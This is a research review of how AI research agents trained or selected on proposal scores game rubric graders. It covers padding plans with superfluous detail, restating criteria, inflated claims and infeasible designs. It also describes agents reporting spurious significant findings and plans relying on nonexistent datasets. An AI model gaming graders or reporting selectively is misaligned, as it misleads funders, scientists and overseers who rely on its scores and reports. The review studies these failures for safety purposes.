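# Gaming the design stage when research agents are rewarded for proposals and protocols

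## What does it mean to reward a research plan instead of a result?

A research agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that proposes scientific studies and may also run them and write them up. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes recent systems as reading earlier work, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. Someone has to grade the output to improve the system and to decide which of its ideas deserve money and laboratory time. The obvious choice is to grade the result, such as an accuracy figure, a p-value or a finished paper. The alternative is to grade the plan, meaning any description of a study written before anyone knows its results, such as a proposal, a protocol or a bare research idea.

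An agent rewarded for its research plan gains nothing by distorting the results, because its reward does not depend on them. But it does gain by making the plan look better than the study would turn out to be.

### Rewards in training and in selection

A reward here is a number assigned to an output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several plans for the same research goal, a grader (usually another language model) scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make plans like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In selection, the system writes many plans and its users keep the few with the best scores, without changing the weights.

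Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did the former. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with a rubric for each goal, which is a list of ten criteria that the grader checks one by one. The grader was a frozen copy of the model they were training, and it had access to the rubric while the plan-writing model did not. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the grader found that the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and using money and effort efficiently. The share of satisfied criteria supplied the main part of the reward, and training did not involve running any of the proposed studies.

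*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses another formula. It breaks a proposal into its component ideas and rates them on three equally weighted criteria: precedence (distance from prior work), feasibility and relevance. The feasibility score is the lowest rating among the proposal's experimental plans, because one impossible phase can make the whole project fail. This is sensible, but the grader still judges feasibility from the proposal's text.

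*HARPA* (2025) describes a scorer for selecting proposals, which ranks them by their likely success. It was trained on data from proposals that an automated agent, CodeScientist, had executed, so it ranks down proposals that CodeScientist could not carry out, such as those that need human participants or private datasets. The score therefore draws on past executions, which a rubric does not offer, but the scorer is meant to let most new proposals go unexecuted.

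### Why anyone would score the plan

The most obvious reason to reward a plan instead of a result is that experiments are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues concede that the ideal way to evaluate a plan would be to carry it out, but they give this reason and others for not doing so. In medicine, no simulator is faithful enough to replace patients, and it would be unethical to let a half-trained model learn by trial and error on real people. They also pointed out that agents struggled to execute even purely digital research. The other reasons still hold, but this last one has weakened. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents managed all of the research engineering.

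The second reason is that a reward for results would encourage selective reporting. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, where a valid test fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. This can happen without deliberate cheating. Suppose an agent studies the effect of a minimum wage on employment, looks at both teenagers and adults, and reports whichever group shows the larger response. The test would have been valid if someone had chosen the group beforehand, but the agent chose it using the same data it then used for the test, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

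A careful reader of the final paper would probably not catch selective reporting. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents reached divergent, often opposite conclusions. Yet 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the problem was which one the agent chose to report. The same problem can arise in the process that decides which of a system's experiments go forward. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that if this process has repeated access to test results and favours the good ones, the system will systematically overstate its performance.

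Agents do not always report selectively. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* read the agents' raw logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. This evidence comes from only two projects, and the wording of the request may matter a good deal, since Gunsilius and colleagues had asked for something compelling. Even so, their agents selected on results only some of the time. Selective reporting is still common enough that rewarding striking results seems unwise.

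### Three human precedents

Human science ran into the same problem much earlier. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) calls it the results paradox. Scientists learn to stay detached from their results, while journals, funders and hiring committees reward them for regularly producing clear, novel, positive findings. Three existing practices shift some of the attention from the results to the plan.

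**Preregistration** is a time-stamped public record of a study's hypotheses, design and analysis, made before the researchers collect or analyse the data. Its main benefit is that readers can later tell which decisions came before the data. US law has required it for some clinical trials since 1997, and psychologists took it up more recently. In its simplest form, researchers fill in a template and upload it to a repository, and the plan receives no score. Binney, Smith and colleagues stress in *Practical Routes to Preregistration* that nobody substantively checks the plan's quality, and that few if any journals require reviewers to compare the finished paper with it. Departures from the plan are correspondingly common. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* cites an audit by Goldacre and colleagues of 76 trials in five leading medical journals, which found high rates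 of outcome-switching, where the published report swaps the promised main outcome for another.

**Registered Reports** add the score through a journal format with two stages of peer review. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can demand changes before the study begins. A good plan earns in-principle acceptance, the journal's promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the approved protocol. At Stage 2, after the study is done, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the protocol and that the conclusions fit the data, but they may not reopen the argument about theory or methods. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed something similar in 1966, and a parapsychology journal used a similar format from 1976 to 1992, but the modern version dates from 2012 and 2013. About 300 journals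 now offer it.

The format seems to change what gets published. Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 4% of ordinary articles failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 56% of Registered Reports. They note that the difference could come from less selective reporting, from authors bringing riskier hypotheses to a format that guarantees publication, or from the format attracting unusually scrupulous authors.

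**Grant review** is the oldest and largest system for scoring plans. Under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework* of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewers give a proposal one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They also judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient, and give an overall score for likely impact. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) says that at least three reviewers write critiques, the panel normally discusses the better half of the applications, and the final score is the average of all members' votes. The same notice criticises fixed funding cut-offs for putting too much emphasis on these scores. The scores are also getting less scrutiny. With more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, NIH's *Continuation of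 Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the share that most panels discuss at 30–35%.

A grant proposal is also vaguer than a Registered Report. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, a guide for authors and editors, says that the methods in a typical funding application are general or approximate and that researchers frequently depart from them once funded.

### What happens after the score

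These systems differ most in what comes after the reviewers have given their verdict. For research agents, three regimes are worth keeping apart.

| Regime | Example | What checks the plan after it has its score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Plan only | Training or selecting a research agent on plan scores | Nothing |
| (b) Plan, then faithful execution | Registered Reports | Stage 2 review: whether the authors followed the protocol, whether the study passed its quality checks, and whether the conclusions fit the data. The direction of the result does not count. |
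| (c) Plan, then results | A grant holder who applies for renewal | Reviewers of the renewal assess what the last funding period produced |

The check in a Registered Report catches plans that nobody can carry out. Authors must certify at Stage 1 that funding, facilities and approvals are in place and that they could start promptly. They must also include tests of whether the experiment worked, such as a positive control (a condition in which the effect is sure to appear if the equipment and procedure are sound), and the journal can reject a Stage 2 paper that fails one. A plan to test something dull will still pass, because Stage 2 reviewers have no say over whether the question was worth asking.

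Grant renewal is a broader but less precise check. Reviewers can notice that a funded project led nowhere, whatever the reason. But the check comes years later, applies only to investigators who reapply, and concerns their record more than the original plan, which they may have abandoned long before. It also brings back the pressure for results. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, warns applicants that reviewers expect to see accomplishments, and advises those whose work is going slowly to wait until they have results to describe.

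Evidence from humans applies only partly to regime (a), which has no later check. Nearly everything known about gaming at the design stage comes from people who expected to do the study, or at least to answer for it. A scientist who promises to enroll 400 patients with a rare disease has to find them. A model in training that makes the same promise is rewarded immediately, and the recruitment never happens. Someone who picks up the plan after the model is in use may discover the problem, but the discovery does not affect the reward unless the developers arrange for it to. The human evidence is therefore a decent guide to the faults that reviewers of plans tend to miss, but a much worse guide to how often an agent trained under regime (a) would exploit them.

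### Score and worth

The plan score, S, is the rating that reviewers or a grading model give a plan before any result exists. The plan worth, V, is what the plan would yield if someone carried it out as written. V is high for a design that would give a clear negative answer to an important question, and near zero for one whose participants do not exist, however well it reads. Akhbari draws the same distinction for automated research in general, between the evaluator that a system optimises and the true quality of its output. He treats the true quality as impossible to compute in practice, and describes the evaluator as the component most exposed to gaming. The problem is harder with plans, because V stays hypothetical unless someone runs the plan.

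S can be useful without matching V. If better plans tend to get better scores, picking by score beats picking at random. Relying heavily on the score causes problems because of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Below, the Goodhart effect means the loss of agreement between S and V once people select plans by S or train a model on it.

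Selecting plans by score is enough on its own to create a gap between score and worth. Write S = V + X, where S is a plan's score, V is its worth, and X is everything else that moves the score, such as fluent prose, a fashionable topic or length. Picking the plans with the highest S favors high X as well as high V. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average only $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$ points of worth, where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances. With equal variances, that is half a point. A plan that scores two points above average is then worth one point more than average, and a plan that scores four points above average is worth two more, so the gap grows from one point to two.

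In that example, harder selection still improves the outcome, but by less than it appears to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works through several distributions and finds that selection stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that outstanding worth is more common than outstanding error. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-ranked options falls towards zero and then turns negative, at which point further selection makes the expected outcome worse. If that happened with research plans, the highest scores would belong mostly to plans that exploit the grader. Nobody can tell from theory alone which case applies to a given rubric.

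Training can do more damage than selection because it changes which plans the model writes. Someone choosing the best of fifty plans is limited to the flaws in those fifty, but training can push the model towards kinds of plan that were rare or absent at the start, and the grader may be badly wrong about those. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual course, in which high reward goes along with real quality early on, but superficial features later come to dominate the score on unfamiliar outputs. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the score keeps climbing while true quality stalls or falls. It is well documented for language models trained on learned models of human preference, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also appears when people merely pick the best of many samples. A few training experiments now provide evidence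 on whether it happens with research plans.

Human science suggests four forms the gap between S and V might take. A proposer can overstate statistical power (the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists), usually by assuming a conveniently large effect. A proposer can choose a safe or trivial hypothesis, which gives reviewers little to object to and teaches little when confirmed. A proposer can write a polished, detailed design that is impossible to carry out with the available time, money, data or participants. And a researcher can run the study before registering it and present the known result as a prediction, which is called PARKing (preregistering after the results are known).

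## What happens to plans when a model is trained on their scores?

The fullest test so far is the rubric-reward experiment by Goel and colleagues. Human experts compared plans from before and after training, and a second language model scored the plans during training without affecting the reward. The experts preferred most of the plans from after training but found them needlessly complicated, and the second model's scores eventually stopped rising while the training scores continued to rise.

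### How the training worked

For each published paper, a language model (Llama-4-Maverick) picked out up to three novel insights and built a training example around each. Each example had a research goal describing the situation the paper's authors had faced, 15 grading criteria, and a reference solution summarising what they did. Another model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cut the criteria to ten and helped select one example per paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

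In one published example, the goal is to design a system that improves the documentation language models rely on when they use software tools. One criterion, already in the goal, is that the system must be fully automated. Another is that the system should decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the documentation. This is not in the goal, so the model has to think of it.

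The model in training, an open model called Qwen-3-30B, wrote eight plans for each goal. A frozen copy of it graded them, and each plan received

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}}-\text{format penalty}$$

The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that met seven of ten criteria scored 0.7, while an 800-word plan that met the same seven scored −0.3.

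The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each plan with the other seven for the same goal. It subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only relative performance matters. If seven plans satisfy six criteria each and the eighth satisfies seven, the eighth is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Training then pushes the model firmly towards that plan, even though it leads by only one criterion, which the grader may have judged wrongly.

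The researchers added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs. A longer plan has more chances to address each criterion, and language models acting as judges tend to give longer text higher scores. The limit did not apply to the model's reasoning before it wrote the final plan. The grader had also been too lenient, so the researchers told it to list a plan's weaknesses before checking the plan against the criteria. This made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of Claude-4-Sonnet.

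The researchers also removed a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from where it started. In a test with a smaller model, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that plans satisfied 29.7% of criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it. The researchers read plans to look for gaming and reported more specific details and fewer unsupported claims.

### What the experts preferred

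The human study covered 100 machine learning goals. For each one, three experts from a pool of 25 compared a plan by the original model with a plan by the trained model, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Trained plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Expected research outcome if implemented to the word | 73.4% |
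| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed on the better plan, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice, but the average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When the experts applied the rubrics themselves, the original model's plans met 73.8% of the criteria and the trained model's plans met 79.8%.

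The experts judged feasibility narrowly, by choosing the plan with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, so the 36.4% does not mean that the trained plans were usually impossible. Still, the trained model did worst on the questions most closely related to carrying out the plan.

The question about outcomes is the closest to what the previous section called plan worth. The experts had to assume that someone would follow the plan exactly, so a plan could win on outcomes and lose on feasibility. Their answers are still forecasts, because nobody carried out the plans, and experts' ratings of research ideas can change considerably once someone carries them out.

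### Where the graders diverged

Claude-4-Sonnet was the held-out grader, whose ratings never entered the training reward. At intervals during training, it applied the same kind of rubric to plans for a separate set of goals. Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about step 120 only the training grader's kept rising. Goel and colleagues interpreted this as over-optimisation.

Each grader had to record which of the general guidelines a plan violated, so the researchers could see where the two graders disagreed. Lack of specific detail was the most common fault at the start. Both graders recorded improvement on it until about step 140, when the held-out grader stopped recording any. On cost and effort efficiency, the training grader recorded improvement while the held-out grader recorded a decline. The researchers read plans from late in training and found more superfluous detail, which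 they suspected was misleading the training grader.

This is roughly what one would expect from the reward. Naming another dataset, threshold or baseline makes a plan look more complete and may satisfy another criterion. The extra step also gives a graduate student more to do, but that lowers the reward only if the grader identifies the step as unnecessary. The word limit does not prevent this, since a model can fit more procedures into the same 750 words.

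The claim that overall quality stopped improving around step 120 rests on a held-out grader, Claude-4-Sonnet, that barely tracked the experts' preferences. On the machine learning goals, its overall preference matched the majority of experts only 50% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5-Thinking did much better, with 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. These figures concern comparisons between whole plans, and Claude-4-Sonnet may have been more reliable when it applied a rubric.

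The evidence on complexity is stronger. The experts noticed it, and a jury of three frontier models rated the trained plans worse than the originals on cost and effort efficiency but better on most other guidelines. A comparison between small models supports this too. Language-model judges preferred the plans of a model trained on the full rubric to those of a model trained only on the goal-specific criteria in 90% of cases for soundness, but in only 29% for feasibility. Only the full rubric included the guideline on efficiency, so adding that guideline along with the others did not make the plans simpler.

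The experts also never saw the most heavily optimised plans, because the human study used the model from step 100, before the overall divergence. The researchers used the held-out grader to decide when to stop, but stopping early did not prevent the loss of feasibility. It is unknown whether experts would have preferred the plans from step 150 or 200.

### The case for the method

Goel and colleagues regard the experiment as a success, arguing that an imperfect grader is good enough if it points training in the right direction. A lot of evidence supports them. The experts preferred the trained model's plans and rated 84% of the automatically extracted criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The obvious alternative, training a model to imitate the reference solutions, reduced the share of criteria satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4% in the small-model tests, because the model copied the style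 of the solutions while ignoring explicit requirements.

The gains also carried over between fields. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, relative to the original model. This transfer makes it less likely that the model had only learned the quirks of one set of papers.

As for the added complexity, they argue that the plans are meant to help human scientists, who can leave out unnecessary steps. That seems reasonable when an experienced researcher reads a single plan, but it is less reassuring when an agent carries out its own plans, or when a funder ranks thousands of them by score without reading most of them closely.

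The researchers guard against over-optimisation by using a stronger held-out grader. A developer training the strongest available model would have no such grader, and the researchers accept that human experts would then have to do the checking during development. Even when stronger models are available, graders may give conflicting results. Rubric scores rose for both the medical and preprint goals, but no human experts compared the plans in those fields. When language models compared whole plans, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the trained model's in 56% to 69% of cases, but Claude-4-Sonnet chose the original model's in about 71%.

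### Points for repeating the question

In the example about tool documentation, a plan could earn a point by saying that the system will be fully automated, because the research goal already contained that requirement. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They gave a language model each research question and its criteria, and had it decide which criteria a reader could infer directly from the question. The model judged that 11.9% of the criteria could be inferred in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and between 17% and 20% in two sets of scholarly and scientific questions. The share was highest in the datasets built by Goel and colleagues, at 31.3% for machine learning and 34.1% for preprints.

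Some criteria should repeat the question, because a plan that ignores a stated constraint is a bad plan, and the experts in the human study had noticed that the original model often ignored such constraints. Goel and colleagues had also instructed their grader to reject plans that claim to handle something without explaining how. Leakage does harm when the grader accepts the claim anyway. The leakage rate measures how many criteria are open to this problem, not how much reward a model actually earned by paraphrasing.

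Wang and colleagues reduced leakage by drawing the question and the answer from separate parts of each paper. A language model extracted the research goal, background, method and experimental design. The question used only the goal and background, and the reference answer only the method and experimental design. Another model then proposed criteria from both and kept the ten most important. Leakage fell to 3.7%, but the model that wrote the criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged whether they leaked, so an independent check would be useful.

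The model still gamed the score when the rubrics were cleaner. In the first of two training stages, called self-distillation, a copy of the model with access to the rubric guided the plan-writing model word by word. In the second, the model received a reward for satisfying the criteria. After each stage, the researchers compared their smallest model with its untrained version on machine learning goals from the earlier dataset, with language models as judges.

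The second stage raised the small model's average on five rubric-scored benchmarks from 25.3 to 27.8, but its overall win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.6% to 68.2%. Its win rate rose on novel insight (63.2% to 80.0%) but fell on scientific soundness (72.0% to 62.1%) and execution quality (71.9% to 66.3%). Wang and colleagues blame the overall decline partly on reward hacking. They say the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria, and the extra complexity hurt it elsewhere. Their reward had no penalty for length. They also point to the balance of the rubrics, in which 64% of the criteria concerned the proposed method and 36% the experiments.

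This may be the clearest case of a plan score rising while a broader judgement of quality falls, although it involves one very small model and no human judges. The second stage undid only some of the improvement from the first, so the trained model was still better than the untrained one.

### Penalising known shortcuts

Another approach is to anticipate how a model might exploit the reward and penalise each exploit. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a small model to propose ideas suited to a particular researcher's taste. The researcher, who could be a person or a language model, first rated 2,000 ideas. A reward model learned to predict those ratings, and its predictions were the main reward for the small model. The risk was that the small model would find features that raised the predicted rating without appealing to the researcher. The paper lists three possible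 features: polished descriptions, repackaged literature, and unsupported claims of completed experiments.

To counter polished wording, they have a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral, plain language, removing promotional phrases and unjustified certainty while keeping the scientific content. The reward model scores only this version, so persuasive wording should give no advantage.

For the other two shortcuts, a second language model acts as a quality judge. It reads the original idea and gives it between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions: faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. An idea loses faithfulness points for inventing results or misrepresenting earlier work, and novelty points for merely renaming or rewording something in the literature. The full reward is

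$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the predicted rating and $q_d$ is the quality judge's score on dimension $d$. An idea can lose up to one point on each dimension. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches 2 points at 4,000. These are large amounts, considering that training raised the average predicted rating by only 0.6 to 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 7.

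In one before-and-after example, the request was for ideas about synthesising practice environments in which language models learn to use tools. The original model proposed a framework for "dynamic" environments with several agents, but said little about how it would work. The trained model proposed a controlled comparison of environments that differ only in how they track changes to their state. The predicted rating rose from 3.27 to 4.64, and the trained model's question is certainly sharper. Its idea also mentions ten existing systems, benchmarks and methods in a single paragraph, while the original model's idea mentioned none. Neutral rewriting would presumably keep these names, because they look like scientific content.

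To see which parts of the reward mattered, Gu and colleagues trained versions of the system with one part removed and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to compare each with the full system on 76 new requests. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system 69 times over the version without the quality judge, 51 times over the version without the predicted ratings, and 45 times over the version without neutral rewriting. The reward model in these runs had also been trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings.

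Apart from penalties for format and length, the version without the quality judge was rewarded only according to a model of Terra's preferences, yet Terra preferred the ideas from the version with the judge. This would be expected if the idea writer had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Alternatively, the quality judge may simply have supplied more information about Terra's preferences, because Terra's own ratings also covered novelty, feasibility and significance.

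The case for neutral rewriting is much weaker. If it made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about one time in seven. There is also no human evidence for any individual safeguard, because the two PhD researchers who compared ideas did not judge the versions with parts removed. Each compared ideas from a model tailored to them with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One preferred the tailored model's ideas in 19 of 30 cases, and the other in 17 of 30.

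### Grader error and rubric omission

A plan can earn an undeserved score because the grader credits it with meeting a criterion it does not meet. It can also meet every criterion and still be poor, because the rubric leaves out something important. A better grader would fix only the first problem.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. Their models answered medical and scientific questions instead of writing research plans, but the reward was again the share of rubric criteria satisfied, weighted by importance. They trained the same small model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then regraded the answers using the same rubrics, so any difference in scores had to come from how the graders applied them.

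Every 25 training iterations, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started receiving credit, and calculated what share of this credit was undeserved:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria and questions. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three frontier models reject it. With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for things the frontier models judged to be missing. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

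The loss also appeared on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians and was not part of the training. The model trained with the weak medical grader scored highest on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The grading errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, inferring something the answer never stated, and giving credit for covering the right general topic. The same errors could plausibly occur with research plans. A plan might name a control group without saying who will be in it, or mention statistical power without a calculation. Graders that credit bare claims of correctness would be especially easy to exploit in the case of statistical power.

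Grader error seems to explain why cost efficiency worsened in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, since the guidelines covered efficiency and the training grader still scored it as improving. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a model of the same family and size as that grader. It wrongly credited 37% of all the medical criteria and 31% of the scientific ones, judged against the majority verdict of their frontier models. Goel and colleagues had made their grader stricter by having it list weaknesses first, so its error rate was probably lower, but a model of this kind seems a poor choice for spotting unnecessary work.

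Rubric omission is harder to fix. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being true or avoiding something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to list what an answer should contain and much harder to list all the ways it could go wrong.

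### When easy points outweigh a fatal flaw

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of this reversal to adding up the criteria to get the reward, which lets a model make up for missing the one thing that matters by collecting easier points elsewhere. In the study, training a small model on clinical consultations raised its score on the detailed rubric criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate physician-written criteria for an appropriate answer from 54.1 to 26.0.

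The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The trained answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, but cutting them by 42% did not restore the lost quality. Grouping the criteria, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it satisfied every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of any criterion. A fuller version, which rewrote the groups and gave each a condition for automatic failure, raised the appropriateness score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The way points are added up therefore explains only part of the problem, and omission may well explain some of the rest.

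Clinical advice could be an unusually bad case. In the same experiments, judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing. On science questions, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model, while the other usually preferred the untrained one. For research plans, the best comparable evidence is the study by Goel and colleagues, in which experts preferred the trained model overall. Nobody has yet shown that training on rubric scores makes research plans worse overall than they were before training.

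However, research plans have the features that caused trouble elsewhere. The goal-specific criteria come from what one published paper did, so they mostly describe things a good plan should include. They may not cover whether the patients exist or whether the assumed effect is believable. In that case, catching these problems depends on the general guideline against overlooked flaws and on a grader that can spot them.

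Each criterion also counts equally toward the score. A plan that satisfies nine of ten criteria but fails the tenth because its participants do not exist earns 0.9, while a workable plan that satisfies eight earns 0.8. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* takes the lowest rating as the feasibility score, but this only partly avoids the problem because that score is then averaged with two others.

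## Do plans that score well hold up when they are carried out?

The experts who compared plans for Goel and colleagues could only forecast what the studies would find. One large experiment has tested such forecasts by having other researchers carry out the ideas that reviewers had rated. The reviewers had rated a language model's ideas above those of human experts, but that advantage disappeared after the studies were done. The experiment shows that plan scores can be misleading, but it doesn't show that training on them makes them less reliable, because the model had not been trained that way.

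### The ideation–execution experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with ideas from the team's earlier study, in which reviewers had judged an AI agent's ideas more novel than those of human experts. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The experts and the agent, which was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both had instructions to propose something feasible within three months.

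The researchers then recruited 43 people with a publication record in the field. Each named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a human or the agent had written it. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the agent. The participants spent 103 hours on average running the experiments, and each submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and comparison methods, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

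| Score (1–10) | AI ideas: before → after | Change | Human ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall, so reviewers may be harder on finished papers than on proposals. That would not explain why the AI ideas lost three times as much.

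Something about the AI proposals seems to have made them look better to reviewers than they were, which in the formula S = V + X means a larger X on average. The selection effect described earlier, in which picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones, does not explain this either, because the researchers assigned ideas at random.

Scores given before execution were also poor predictors of how ideas ranked within each group afterwards. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02, respectively. AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting tended to score lower on excitement afterwards (−0.32). With so few ideas, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and a modest positive correlation remains possible. But these results provide no evidence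 that a funder who picked the top-scoring proposals would have ended up with the best projects.

### What reviewers missed

Before execution, reviewers tended to assume that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The same reviewer admitted that the method might not work and might teach nobody anything. After execution, reviewers nearly always took the results into account. They marked down another AI idea because it did little better than asking the model to be empathetic.

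Reviewers also rarely discussed the details of the experiments when they had only the proposal. After execution, they complained about missing comparisons, unsuitable measures, high computing costs and methods that would not generalise. Some of these problems, such as listing only weak comparison methods, must have been visible in the proposals, but reviewers seem to have noticed them only when they had results to interpret.

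The participants found other problems when they tried to follow the plans. One AI idea called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset called Moral Scenarios, which the participant dropped because it did not exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the social information about speakers that the experiment needed. A third included a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout, which requires access to a network's internal workings, but the models in the experiment did not allow that access.

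The agent was also worse than humans at judging how much time and money a plan would take. Six of its 24 ideas called for human evaluation that the participants replaced with automatic evaluation, while none of the human ideas needed this change. One of the agent's plans called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the plan singled this out as a potentially major contribution. The participant used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation.

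These substitutions do not explain most of the gap. When Si and colleagues excluded the six ideas, the remaining AI ideas still fell by 1.92 points on effectiveness. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, and most were routine, such as choosing sample sizes or writing out the exact prompts.

The repairs complicate the comparison between score and worth. Nobody can carry out a plan as written if it depends on a nonexistent dataset, and the participants fixed such problems before anyone reviewed the results, so the repairs probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The effectiveness score has the opposite effect, because it rewards methods that beat their competitors, and a well-designed study can be valuable even if its method fails. Part of the fall therefore reflects misplaced optimism about results rather than poor design.

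### How far the result reaches

The AI ideas scored below the human ideas on every measure after execution, but this does not establish that they were worse. Most of the differences are significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. When each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues accept that they could not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores between proposal and result.

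Participants spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. This could have led to poorer execution and lower scores, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

The bigger limits are that the experiment covered only prompting studies, used a model from 2024, and tested an agent that had not been trained on plan scores. Prompting studies are cheap and quick, so the findings may not carry over to fields where a study needs patients or a laboratory. Training on plan scores could widen the gap by teaching a model what impresses reviewers, or narrow it by teaching the model to write better plans. The lower feasibility ratings in the experiment by Goel and colleagues are a reason to worry that training could widen the gap, but nobody has carried out plans written before and after such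 training.

### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports finding no later results for the experiment.

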